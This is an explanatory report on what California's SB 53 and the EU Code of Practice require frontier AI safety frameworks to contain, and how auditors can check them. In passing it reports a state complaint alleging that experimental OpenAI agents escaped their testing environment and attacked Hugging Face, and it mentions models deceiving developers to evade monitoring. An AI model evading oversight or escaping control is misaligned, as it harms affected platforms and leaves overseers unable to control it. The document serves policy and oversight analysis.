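# Legally required contents of developers' frontier AI safety frameworks, and their use as audit criteria

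## Safety frameworks, the laws that require them, and what an audit needs

A frontier AI safety framework sets out how the developer of a highly capable AI model will assess and manage the severe risks the model could create, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers write these frameworks themselves, and until recently no law required them. Two regimes now set out what the frameworks must cover. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The other regime is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which dates from 10 July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that signs it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act commits to writing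 a framework and giving it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

Once a company has a duty to follow its own policy, somebody has to check whether it did, and the obvious standard is the policy itself. An outsider therefore needs to be able to test each sentence, which matters less when the policy only explains the company to customers and critics.

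### What goes into a framework

In most frameworks, the developer names dangerous capabilities, sets the level at which each would call for stronger protection (a capability threshold), tests its models, and commits to particular safeguards if a model reaches that level. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual parts as evaluations that try to draw out everything a model can do, capability thresholds, security measures against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and mitigations that range from restricting access to pausing development. Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously. They usually also state who makes the decisions and how the company revises the document.

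Google's threshold for cyber risk is a representative example. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a model reaches Google's "critical capability level" if it can significantly assist high-impact cyberattacks and cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. Google also set a lower early-warning threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed in 2025. The company thought a later version might reach the critical level within months.

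An auditor could check that Google ran the test and reported the result, but it is much harder to settle whether a tenfold fall in cost is the right threshold. Bengio and colleagues find that developers lack clear methods for defining acceptable risk or linking capabilities to it, and that many risk thresholds are therefore implicit in the response a company chooses and do not rest on measured evidence of harm. Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold can also require judgement. Anthropic, for example, added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, not because a test had shown that it did.

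### From voluntary policy to legal duty

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish such frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. By November 2025, Bengio and colleagues had counted at least twelve companies with a framework, more than half of which had first adopted one that year.

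None of this obliged a company to keep its commitments. In a study of earlier voluntary commitments, cited in the same update, companies performed best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. The study is only indirect evidence about frameworks because it covered other promises, but weight security is also a standard part of a framework. California state senator Scott Wiener expanded his bill, SB 53, in July 2025. The press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the bill as a way to write developers' existing voluntary commitments into law.

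It was his second attempt, and the first, SB 1047, went well beyond disclosure. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, to be able to shut it down, and not to release it if it posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor to assess their compliance with the bill, under auditing standards set by a new state Board of Frontier Models. The legislature and a public board would therefore have set the audit criteria.

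Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. He agreed that developers had to adopt safety protocols.

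Newsom then convened a working group under Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, which published the California Report in June 2025. Its main principle is "trust but verify". Developers know their own models best, so policy should draw on their expertise and have them disclose what they know, in a way that lets outsiders validate their claims. Bommasani and colleagues treat transparency as a means to an end and say it is often not enough without a way to verify what companies disclose.

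Much of the report's support for this is historical. For example, ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent while the company publicly called climate projections uncertain. The report explicitly does not attribute the motives of oil or tobacco companies to AI developers, which limits the analogy. But the information gap does not depend on motive, because whoever runs the tests learns the results first and can choose what to pass on. The report takes no position on any particular bill.

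### How the auditor dropped out of SB 53

In July 2025, SB 53 included independent audits. Wiener agreed to amendments that would have required large developers to undergo one every year from 2030, a delay meant to give the young market of AI auditors time to grow. The auditor would have examined whether the developer had complied with its own safety protocol (the bill's name for a framework at that stage) and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the developer's practices. The developer would have kept the full report and sent a high-level summary to the Attorney General within 30 days.

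The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the amendment by comparing self-assessment to students grading their own exams. It also noted that New York's legislature had just passed a bill with an audit requirement, the RAISE Act. People who commented on the working group's draft had complained that the field lacked evaluation standards and that evaluators struggled to get access to models. The 2030 start date was a concession to that complaint. A later start would not have fixed the amendment's other weakness, which was that the July version of SB 53 would have had auditors measure developers against the developers' own text rather than against the law, as SB 1047 would have done.

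The audit requirement lasted less than two months. Amendments of 5 September removed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, lists the removal first among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Some of the others also bear on auditing:

- The July text called for a description "in specific detail" of each topic. The September text asks how the developer "approaches" each of ten topics.
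- Developers no longer have to state how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments.
- The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. A "large frontier developer" is now one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group took in more than $500 million in the previous year.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation.
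- Contractors lost whistleblower protection. The committee's staff pointed out that this leaves outside auditors, and people whom developers hire to probe models for weaknesses, without it.

The July text required a developer to "write, implement" and publish its protocol. In September the California legislature made the duty to follow it more explicit by requiring developers to "comply with" their frameworks, and a developer that breaks its own framework now faces a penalty. But the same round of amendments removed the independent person who would have checked compliance.

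The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September by 59 votes to 7, the Senate agreed a day later by 29 to 8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists annual independent audits among the most controversial parts of SB 1047 that the new law left out. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argues that this omission made OpenAI's complaint that regulation stifles innovation look even weaker. In February 2026 Wiener predicted that audit provisions could return under California's next governor, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported. For now, verifying what companies claim falls largely to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies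 to do this, and adds that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

### The parts of an audit

In an audit, an independent examiner gathers evidence, measures subject matter against criteria, and states a conclusion that people other than the audited party can rely on. These people are called the intended users, and the justified confidence they gain is called assurance. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's ISAE 3000 is the general international standard for such work outside financial statements. It uses the term "assurance engagement", but people debating AI usually say "audit".

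Suppose the subject matter is a developer's testing of one model before release. The criteria are then the framework's passages on testing. The evidence might include test logs, dated approvals and interviews with the staff who ran the tests. The conclusion might be that the developer tested the model, in all material respects, as its framework describes. The intended users could be a regulator, an insurer, a large customer or the public. Without criteria, the auditor could offer only a personal view of whether the testing looked sensible.

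Auditing differs from evaluating a model, although some people who commented on the California Report's draft used the word "audit" for both. An evaluator tests what a model can do, while an auditor checks whether the developer's conduct, or its account of that conduct, matches the criteria. SB 53 lost its provision for outside audits, but it still requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards.

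Before taking on the work, an auditor under ISAE 3000 must decide whether the criteria are suitable. The standard requires five characteristics:

- Relevance: the criteria lead to information that helps the intended users make decisions.
- Completeness: they do not omit factors that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent results.
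- Neutrality: they produce information free from bias.
- Understandability: the intended users can understand that information.

In a financial audit, the company has usually applied rules that an accounting standards body wrote after public consultation. Under ISAE 3000, a company may design its own criteria, but the auditor must judge whether they are fit for use.

Some of that judgement is fairly easy for a safety framework. The law settles much of the relevance question by fixing the subject. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. Any competent reader can spot poor reliability and poor understandability by reading the framework. If a developer promises "appropriate testing", for example, the reader will notice that two auditors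 could disagree about what that means, and can ask for a definition.

Completeness is harder to audit because the auditor has to know from another source what the framework should have contained. A statutory list of topics helps the auditor spot a topic the developer skipped altogether, but not a test or an awkward scenario missing from a topic the developer covered.

Neutrality suffers most directly, because the developer picks the thresholds, the tests and the exceptions, often with a good idea of how its next model will score. In California it also knows that a broken promise can cost up to $1 million. This can skew the result even when the developer acts in good faith, since a careful lawyer will advise it to promise what it already does. Publication creates pressure in the other direction by letting critics compare one developer's promises with another's. Anthropic also argued, in a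 letter of support printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that without the law developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes in order to compete. That is a reasonable argument for making frameworks compulsory, but it does not make the criteria in them neutral. The audit in the July bill would not have made them neutral either, since its test of clarity covered only reliability and understandability.

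### Three checks

An examiner can run three separate checks on a framework. A content check tests whether the framework covers everything that the law or the Code requires. An adherence check tests whether the developer followed its framework. An adequacy check tests whether the developer's commitments are enough for the risk.

Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, has a framework with a passage on every topic the law lists. On biological weapons, it promises to give each new model a 300-question multiple-choice exam before release, to add filters against dangerous answers if the model scores above 90 per cent, and to have its safety committee review the result. The new model scores 84 per cent. The committee reviews the result, records its decision and approves release without the filters. Larkfield passes the content check, and it also passes the adherence check because it did what it had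 promised.

But the model can also coach a novice through the mistakes that usually ruin a laboratory procedure, and the exam didn't measure that. Bommasani and colleagues warn that multiple-choice exams written for people may be a poor proxy for what a model can do in use. Larkfield therefore fails the adequacy check. A clean report on the other two checks would be accurate but would mislead any reader who took it to mean that the model was safe. Conversely, a developer that sets itself a demanding test and runs it a week late fails on adherence while creating less danger than Larkfield.

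The checks also differ in what the examiner needs. A content check requires only the framework and the list of required topics. An adherence check requires access to the developer's records and staff. An adequacy check requires a benchmark from outside the framework, because an examiner cannot judge whether a framework is sufficient by using the framework itself as the standard.

Under California's SB 53, anyone can read the published framework, apart from redactions, but the statute gives no independent auditor a right to see anything more. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the full framework, and the public gets a summary only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate risk. Of the three checks, adequacy looks the most doubtful in California, where the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what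 developers disclose.

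## Checking a framework against California's ten required topics

In California, a content check compares a framework with the ten topics listed in section 22757.12(a) of the Business and Professions Code, which is part of SB 53. An examiner must first establish that the law requires the developer to have a framework, and which risks the framework has to address. Both points depend on definitions in the enacted text, which AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

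### Who must publish a framework

Only a large frontier developer must publish a framework. A general-purpose model is a frontier model if its training uses more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore built a frontier model, although neither stage would exceed the threshold alone. A company also becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

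A firm that does a little fine-tuning on another company's model probably doesn't need a framework, even if the model is over the threshold. The definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". If a firm downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with a thousandth of that, the combined training is over the threshold, but the firm itself has used very little computing power.

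The $500 million revenue test combines a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner. A small laboratory inside a large group therefore counts as large, while an independent start-up with billions in investment but few sales does not. The start-up would still have to publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but an examiner would have no legally required framework to check it against.

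The law can apply to developers based outside California. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) interprets it as covering any developer whose models Californians can use, which in effect means every major developer. According to the same article, only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations in July 2026, but analysts projected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

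Outsiders can often find a company's revenue, but they usually have to estimate how much computing power it used for training. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to these definitions, it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them. Until the legislature changes the definitions, an examiner may have to take the developer's word that a model falls below the computing threshold.

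### Which risks the framework has to address

SB 53 limits catastrophic risk by its cause as well as by the scale of the harm. The incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
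- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's cyberattack category excludes attacks that a human supervises. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the attack falls outside the category however much the model helped. The July 2025 draft, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised it, would have covered a model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Google's threshold for cyber risk depends on how much a model helps attackers, so it goes further than SB 53 requires.

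The definition is also limited to harm from a single incident. The July draft of the bill included harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", but the enacted text does not. A model that stole $100,000 from each of 20,000 people in unconnected thefts would do $2 billion of damage but might not create a catastrophic risk under the statute. Another change since July broadened the definition by lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 50.

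The legislature also excluded some risks. A framework need not cover lawful activity by the federal government, falls in the value of shares, or harm that a model and other software cause together if the model did not materially contribute. It also need not cover information that anyone could get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This last exclusion fits the idea of marginal risk, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took from the California Report. Under that idea, lawmakers should concentrate on dangers beyond those that search engines and other earlier technologies already create.

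A developer would often be wrong to claim that exclusion just because every fact in a dangerous answer appears in some journal. In the committee's example, a search engine can lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine the information and guide the user through making one. If a framework relies on the exclusion, the examiner should look for a comparison between what the model provides and what public sources already provide.

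One passage may not be enough for some topics, so the examiner should check whether the developer's thresholds, mitigations and internal-use rules address each of the three causes. A framework that has a detailed threshold for biological weapons but nothing on models evading control covers only part of the thresholds topic.

### The ten topics

SB 53 does not define a good answer to any of the topics. The third column below is a working guide to what an examiner would need to see. Some of it follows the more detailed July draft, which would have required developers to state, for example, whom they would notify after an incident and when.

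| Topic | What the developer must describe | A substantive answer contains | An empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards | How it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices | The name and edition of each standard, the passages that follow it, and any departures | "We take account of relevant standards." |
| 2. Thresholds | How it defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assesses whether a model has them | A capability level for each kind of risk, the tests used, and the result that counts as reaching the level | "We watch for dangerous capabilities." |
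| 3. Mitigations | How it applies mitigations based on those assessments | The safeguards that each threshold triggers, when they must be in place, and how the developer tests them | "We apply mitigations where appropriate." |
| 4. Review before use | How it reviews the assessments and the adequacy of mitigations when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house | Who decides, on what evidence, and what result would stop the launch | "Safety is part of every launch decision." |
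| 5. Third parties | How it uses outsiders to assess risks and mitigations | Which assessments go to outsiders, what access they get, and who must respond to their findings | "We value outside expertise." |
| 6. Updates | How it revisits the framework, with any triggers, and decides that a model is substantially modified | Events that prompt a review, and a measurable test of substantial modification | "This is a living document." |
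| 7. Security of weights | How it protects unreleased model weights from tampering or transfer by insiders and outsiders | Access controls, logs, and the kinds of attacker the protections should withstand | "We use industry-leading security." |
| 8. Incidents | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | What it monitors, who must be told, deadlines, and first steps | "We take incidents seriously." |
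| 9. Governance | How its internal governance ensures that it carries out these processes | Named roles, a check that staff followed the procedures, and a route for raising failures | "Our leaders are committed to safety." |
| 10. Internal use | How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including models that get round oversight | When testing happens, what systems the model can reach, who monitors it, and how staff can stop it | "Internal use is subject to our policies." |

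Only the standards topic refers to benchmarks outside the developer's own document. It does not specify any, and a developer can satisfy it by explaining how it decides which standards to adopt.

An examiner checking the incident topic needs to use the statutory definition of a critical safety incident, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A framework could therefore cover this topic fully without explaining what staff should do if they discover that someone has copied the weights. A sensible developer would include those instructions, but the content check does not require them.

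The legislature left "internal use" undefined, so it is unclear whether the internal-use topic covers experiments on a model still in development. This matters because in July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards while experimenting, missed signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped the testing environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. No court has tested those allegations. But a framework that applied its internal-use rules only to finished models would not cover such a case, so an examiner should check that the framework states whether training and testing count as internal use.

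### What the verbs require

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. These are four separate duties. For example, a developer that hires testers and buys equipment has begun to implement its testing procedure, but it fails to comply if it skips the test for one release.

All four verbs have the framework as their object. The legislature required developers to have a document about assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and to follow it, rather than requiring them to assess those risks and reduce them to some level. The duty to comply is therefore only as demanding as the promises the developer has made.

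The other verbs require a document that "describes how" the developer "approaches" each topic. An examiner can use "describes how" as a modest test. A sentence such as "We take incidents seriously" names a topic but doesn't describe how the developer deals with it, so the examiner can record the topic as mentioned but not described. Every entry in the last column of the table fails this test, even though a keyword search would find all ten topics.

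"Approaches" is a weaker word, and it is less clear whether a developer's approach can be not to do something. Under the July draft, a developer had to state "the extent to which, and how" it would use third parties, which plainly allowed the answer "not at all". The enacted topic lacks those words. A lawyer could argue that the legislature removed the option of not using third parties, or that "approaches" is broad enough to include it. Two pieces of evidence favour the broader reading. In the separate transparency report, a large developer must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which could be zero. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also told legislators that developers would have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

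### A framework in ten sentences

Brackwater, a hypothetical large frontier developer, publishes this framework:

1. Every December we read new national standards, international standards and industry best practices, and adopt any that we find useful.
2. A model reaches our threshold if it could cause any of the three kinds of catastrophe listed in SB 53, and one engineer spends an afternoon before release looking for signs of this.
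3. If the engineer finds such signs, we add a warning to the model's terms of use.
4. Before deciding on release or extensive internal use, the chief executive reads the engineer's one-page note and considers whether the warning is adequate.
5. We use no third parties to assess risks or mitigations.
6. We reread this document every January, and treat a model as substantially modified when we give it a new name.
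7. We keep unreleased weights on servers that insiders and outsiders can open only with a password.
8. Staff who notice a critical safety incident email the legal department, which decides what to do.
9. Once a year the engineer confirms to the chief executive that we have followed these procedures.
10. Before staff use a model extensively, the engineer spends an afternoon looking for signs that it could cause a catastrophe or get round our oversight.

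Each sentence matches one topic. Nearly all the sentences describe a procedure, unlike the empty answers in the table, and an auditor could easily test most of them by asking for the engineer's diary, the one-page note and the terms of use. Brackwater, like Larkfield, would probably pass an adherence check, even though an afternoon's work and a warning are not a serious response to a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

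### Whether SB 53 sets a minimum

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the statute allows frameworks like Brackwater's. ARI says nothing in SB 53 stops a large company from announcing in effect that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" because it considers them unimportant. ARI adds that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk, even one it has found in a model already on the market. ARI wrote this to oppose copying the statute into federal law, so it had a reason to stress the gaps, but readers can check its claims against the statute's text.

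The best reply to ARI's example of a company that announces that it does nothing is based on SB 53's definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Such a company has documented no protocols, so the Attorney General could argue that it has failed to publish a framework at all, rather than published a weak one, and that failure is a violation that carries a penalty. This reply seems to defeat ARI's example if the company really does nothing.

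It is much less useful against Brackwater. The company's afternoon of checking counts as a protocol for assessing risk, and its warning counts as a measure meant to mitigate it. The definition states the protocols' purpose but has no word such as "reasonable", "effective" or "sufficient" that would let a court ask how well they work. Sentence 5 is the most open to challenge, because a company that uses no third parties has no procedure to describe. If that were a violation, Brackwater could fix it by paying a consultant to read the engineer's note.

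Another reply relies on section 5(b) of the act, which directs courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes". That would help the Attorney General against a developer that uses vague phrases to conceal what it does, because vagueness defeats transparency. But if the act's purpose is disclosure, Brackwater has served it fairly well, because anyone who reads its ten sentences learns exactly how little the company does, and customers, journalists and legislators can react.

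The Attorney General would therefore need to show that the act's purposes include a level of protection. The legislature's findings offer some support, since they say that not all developers were providing reporting "consistent and sufficient to ensure necessary transparency and protection of the public". The mention of protection suggests an aim beyond disclosure, but the remedy in the next sentence is "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". A later finding separates the two aims more clearly. The legislature intends "to create more transparency", while safety "will depend in part on" developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The legislature seems to hope for due care alongside the act. In any case, findings can help a court interpret an unclear duty, but they do not normally create a new one.

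The bill's history also supports ARI's position. Legislators could have set a standard in SB 53 by following other bills, such as SB 1047, which included a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. ARI cites another example, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed, which required reasonable safety protocols. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the July 2025 hearing that the bill was based on developers "defining their own safety protocols", publishing them and then having to follow them. The September amendments reduced how much a developer had to explain, but the July text had not required any level of protection either.

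If a court held that one afternoon of testing was too little, it would have to decide whether a week was enough, and the ten topics give no basis for deciding, so a judge might hesitate to penalise a company for missing a level that nobody had set.

SB 53 is better read as requiring an actual procedure on the topics it lists, described well enough that a reader can tell what the developer does, while letting the developer decide how strong the procedure is. ARI's literal example therefore probably breaks the law, but ARI is right that the commitments need not reach any level of sufficiency. An examiner who passes Brackwater on content should therefore say in the report that the check covered only the subjects addressed, not whether the commitments are sufficient. ARI's other point, about a risk found after release, also holds, except that a developer that has promised in its framework to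 act on such a finding must do so, and Brackwater has promised only a warning.

### Guidance, amendments and rulings so far

As of November 2026, there is no known court ruling or official guidance on how much a framework must contain. Guidance is lacking partly because SB 53 gives neither the Office of Emergency Services nor the Department of Technology the power to specify what a good answer to the ten topics looks like. The Office, which receives incident reports, may adopt regulations recognising equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. The Department may recommend changes to the definitions of who is covered.

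The first major lawsuit may not settle how to interpret the ten topics. On 16 November 2026 the Attorney General of California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on the breach of another statute, so a question about OpenAI's framework could still arise. But a court could decide the whole case on whether OpenAI misled the public or created a nuisance.

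A change in the law looks more likely to supply a minimum. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors and verification organisations. As described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the bills deal with who may assess AI systems, not with what a framework must contain. The recommendations he released on 18 November go further, proposing that "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards" for all AI companies. This proposal would be hard to explain if the state believed SB 53 already contained such standards, though it is not an official interpretation of the act.

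The recommendations have no legal force without legislation, UA.News reported in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Legislators can start proposing new bills on 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If they adopt baseline standards, a California content check will involve comparing Brackwater's afternoon of testing with a level set by the state. At present, the check can only confirm that Brackwater has described its testing.

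## Checking a framework against the EU Code of Practice

Brackwater passes a content check in California by describing an afternoon of testing. It would fail one under the EU Code of Practice, because signatories must set measurable limits for their models and explain why those limits keep the risk acceptable. An examiner can hold only signatories to the Code's requirements, and one whose framework covers them all may still breach the AI Act.

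### The AI Act and the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act legally requires a company that puts a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" on the EU market to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. The company must also notify the AI Office when a model falls into this category, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains. Systemic risks are those that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause widespread harm, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights.

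The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold, and it has no revenue test. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the Code's final text and a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter. The experts assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic risk obligations, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

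Article 55 does not mention frameworks, so only a company that signs the Code has to write one. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. The Commission also tells companies that signing means less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way.

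Under the Code's statement of objectives, adhering to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. The AI Office could agree that a framework contains everything the Code requires and still find that the developer failed to mitigate a serious risk. An examiner who has checked a framework's contents should therefore report only whether they meet the Code's requirements, and leave open whether the developer complies with Article 55.

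### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Euronews (2025) reported about 26 signatories in August 2025, so an examiner should check the current list rather than launch coverage. A listed company may not have a framework, since the safety chapter is relevant only to the few signatories with the most advanced models.

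Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not listed as signatories. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, as Euronews pointed out, and so does any other company with a model on the EU market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may demonstrate compliance through other appropriate methods. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to require documents and any other information it needs to verify compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

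For a non-signatory such as Meta, the examiner has no agreed list of contents. Meta would have to show that its evaluations, mitigations, incident reporting and security meet Article 55, whatever documents it uses to do so. An examiner could still compare its framework with the Code, but a missing item would be a reason to ask how Meta deals with the subject, not a failure in itself. A model's release date also matters, because companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act.

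### What the framework must contain

Measure 1.1 sets out what a framework must contain. It begins with a general requirement that is easy to overlook, which is to give a high-level description of all the signatory's existing and planned processes and measures for assessing and mitigating systemic risk under the safety chapter. The glossary defines mitigations broadly enough to include cybersecurity and incident reporting, so a framework that covers every specific item below but omits the protection of model weights is incomplete.

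The framework must also address four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must address any other systemic risks they identify as well. California's SB 53 has no equivalent of the manipulation category, and it leaves out cyberattacks that a human directs with a model's help, which the Code includes.

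The first specific item is **trigger points**, the moments during a model's life when the developer will run quick evaluations. A signatory must describe and justify them. It might, for example, run an automated hacking test every time it doubles the computing power used in training, or whenever it gives a model a new tool. Brackwater's engineer looks for problems only before release or extensive internal use, so the company could train a model for months without checking it. Because the Code covers a model's whole life, including development, it mostly avoids the uncertainty in California's law about whether "internal use" includes experiments.

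The developer must also describe and justify its **risk acceptance criteria**, which it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. These normally consist of systemic risk tiers, which are levels of capability similar to the thresholds in existing frameworks.

The framework must also outline the **safeguards for each tier**, but the Code requires only a high-level description. A statement such as "At this level we will give access only to vetted security firms" would probably be enough for a content check, although an auditor would later need to know how the company vets those firms.

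The Code requires **forecasts**, which SB 53 does not. For each risk with tiers, the signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must set out its assumptions and uncertainties. If Brackwater forecasts a 70 per cent chance of passing its next cyber tier by March 2028, the AI Office can ask whether the safeguards for that tier will be ready by then, and can later compare the forecast with what happened. The Signatory Taskforce, in which signatories and the AI Office discuss how to apply the Code, took up forecasting at its third meeting. Measure 1.1 already requires these estimates, although Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes them as a proposal.

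On **outside input**, the framework must state whether governments or other external actors influence decisions to develop, release or use a model and, if so, by what process. This item excludes independent evaluations of the model because the Code covers them separately. The words "whether and, if so" plainly allow a company to answer that no outside actor has any influence, so it doesn't need the argument about the word "approaches" that Brackwater's lawyers might have to make in California.

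The remaining two items are **responsibilities**, meaning who in the company manages systemic risk, and the **update process**, including how the company decides that a new version has the necessary internal approvals. The Code calls a version with those approvals "confirmed".

The date of confirmation also sets a deadline for disclosure. A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before putting that model on the market. Under Measure 1.4, it then has five business days to give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework. A company that uses all the available time can therefore deliver its framework about a week before launch. The AI Office would have little time to object, and the Code does not require its approval before launch.

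Some signatories may explain for themselves how their practices match the Code. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with the Code. Such an outline can help an examiner find the relevant passages, but the examiner still has to check the content of the framework itself.

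Measure 1.2 requires signatories to implement what their frameworks describe, much as SB 53 requires developers to comply with theirs. The measure also sets out steps that every signatory must take, whatever its framework says. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again.

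### Tiers and the decision to proceed

Under Measure 4.1, the signatory must set its acceptance criteria for each of the four specified risks as tiers based on what a model can do. It may add other factors, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. For any other systemic risk, it can use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

The tiers must be measurable. Brackwater's current threshold, a model that "could cause" a catastrophe, fails this requirement because it gives the engineer nothing to measure. A number alone isn't always enough. Google's cyber threshold includes a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack, but applying it requires an estimate of what attackers would spend with and without the model. An examiner should therefore look for the method of making such estimates as well as the number.

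The framework must include at least one tier that the current model has not reached. Otherwise, a developer whose model had reached the top tier would face no further limit, however much more capable the model became. The rule makes the developer think about the next tier before its model reaches it.

When applying the criteria, the developer must include a safety margin that accounts for three sources of error: the model may become more capable after testing, the tests may have missed some of its capabilities, and attackers may get round the safeguards. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" for the risk but doesn't specify how large it should be. Finally, the developer must justify how its criteria ensure that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.

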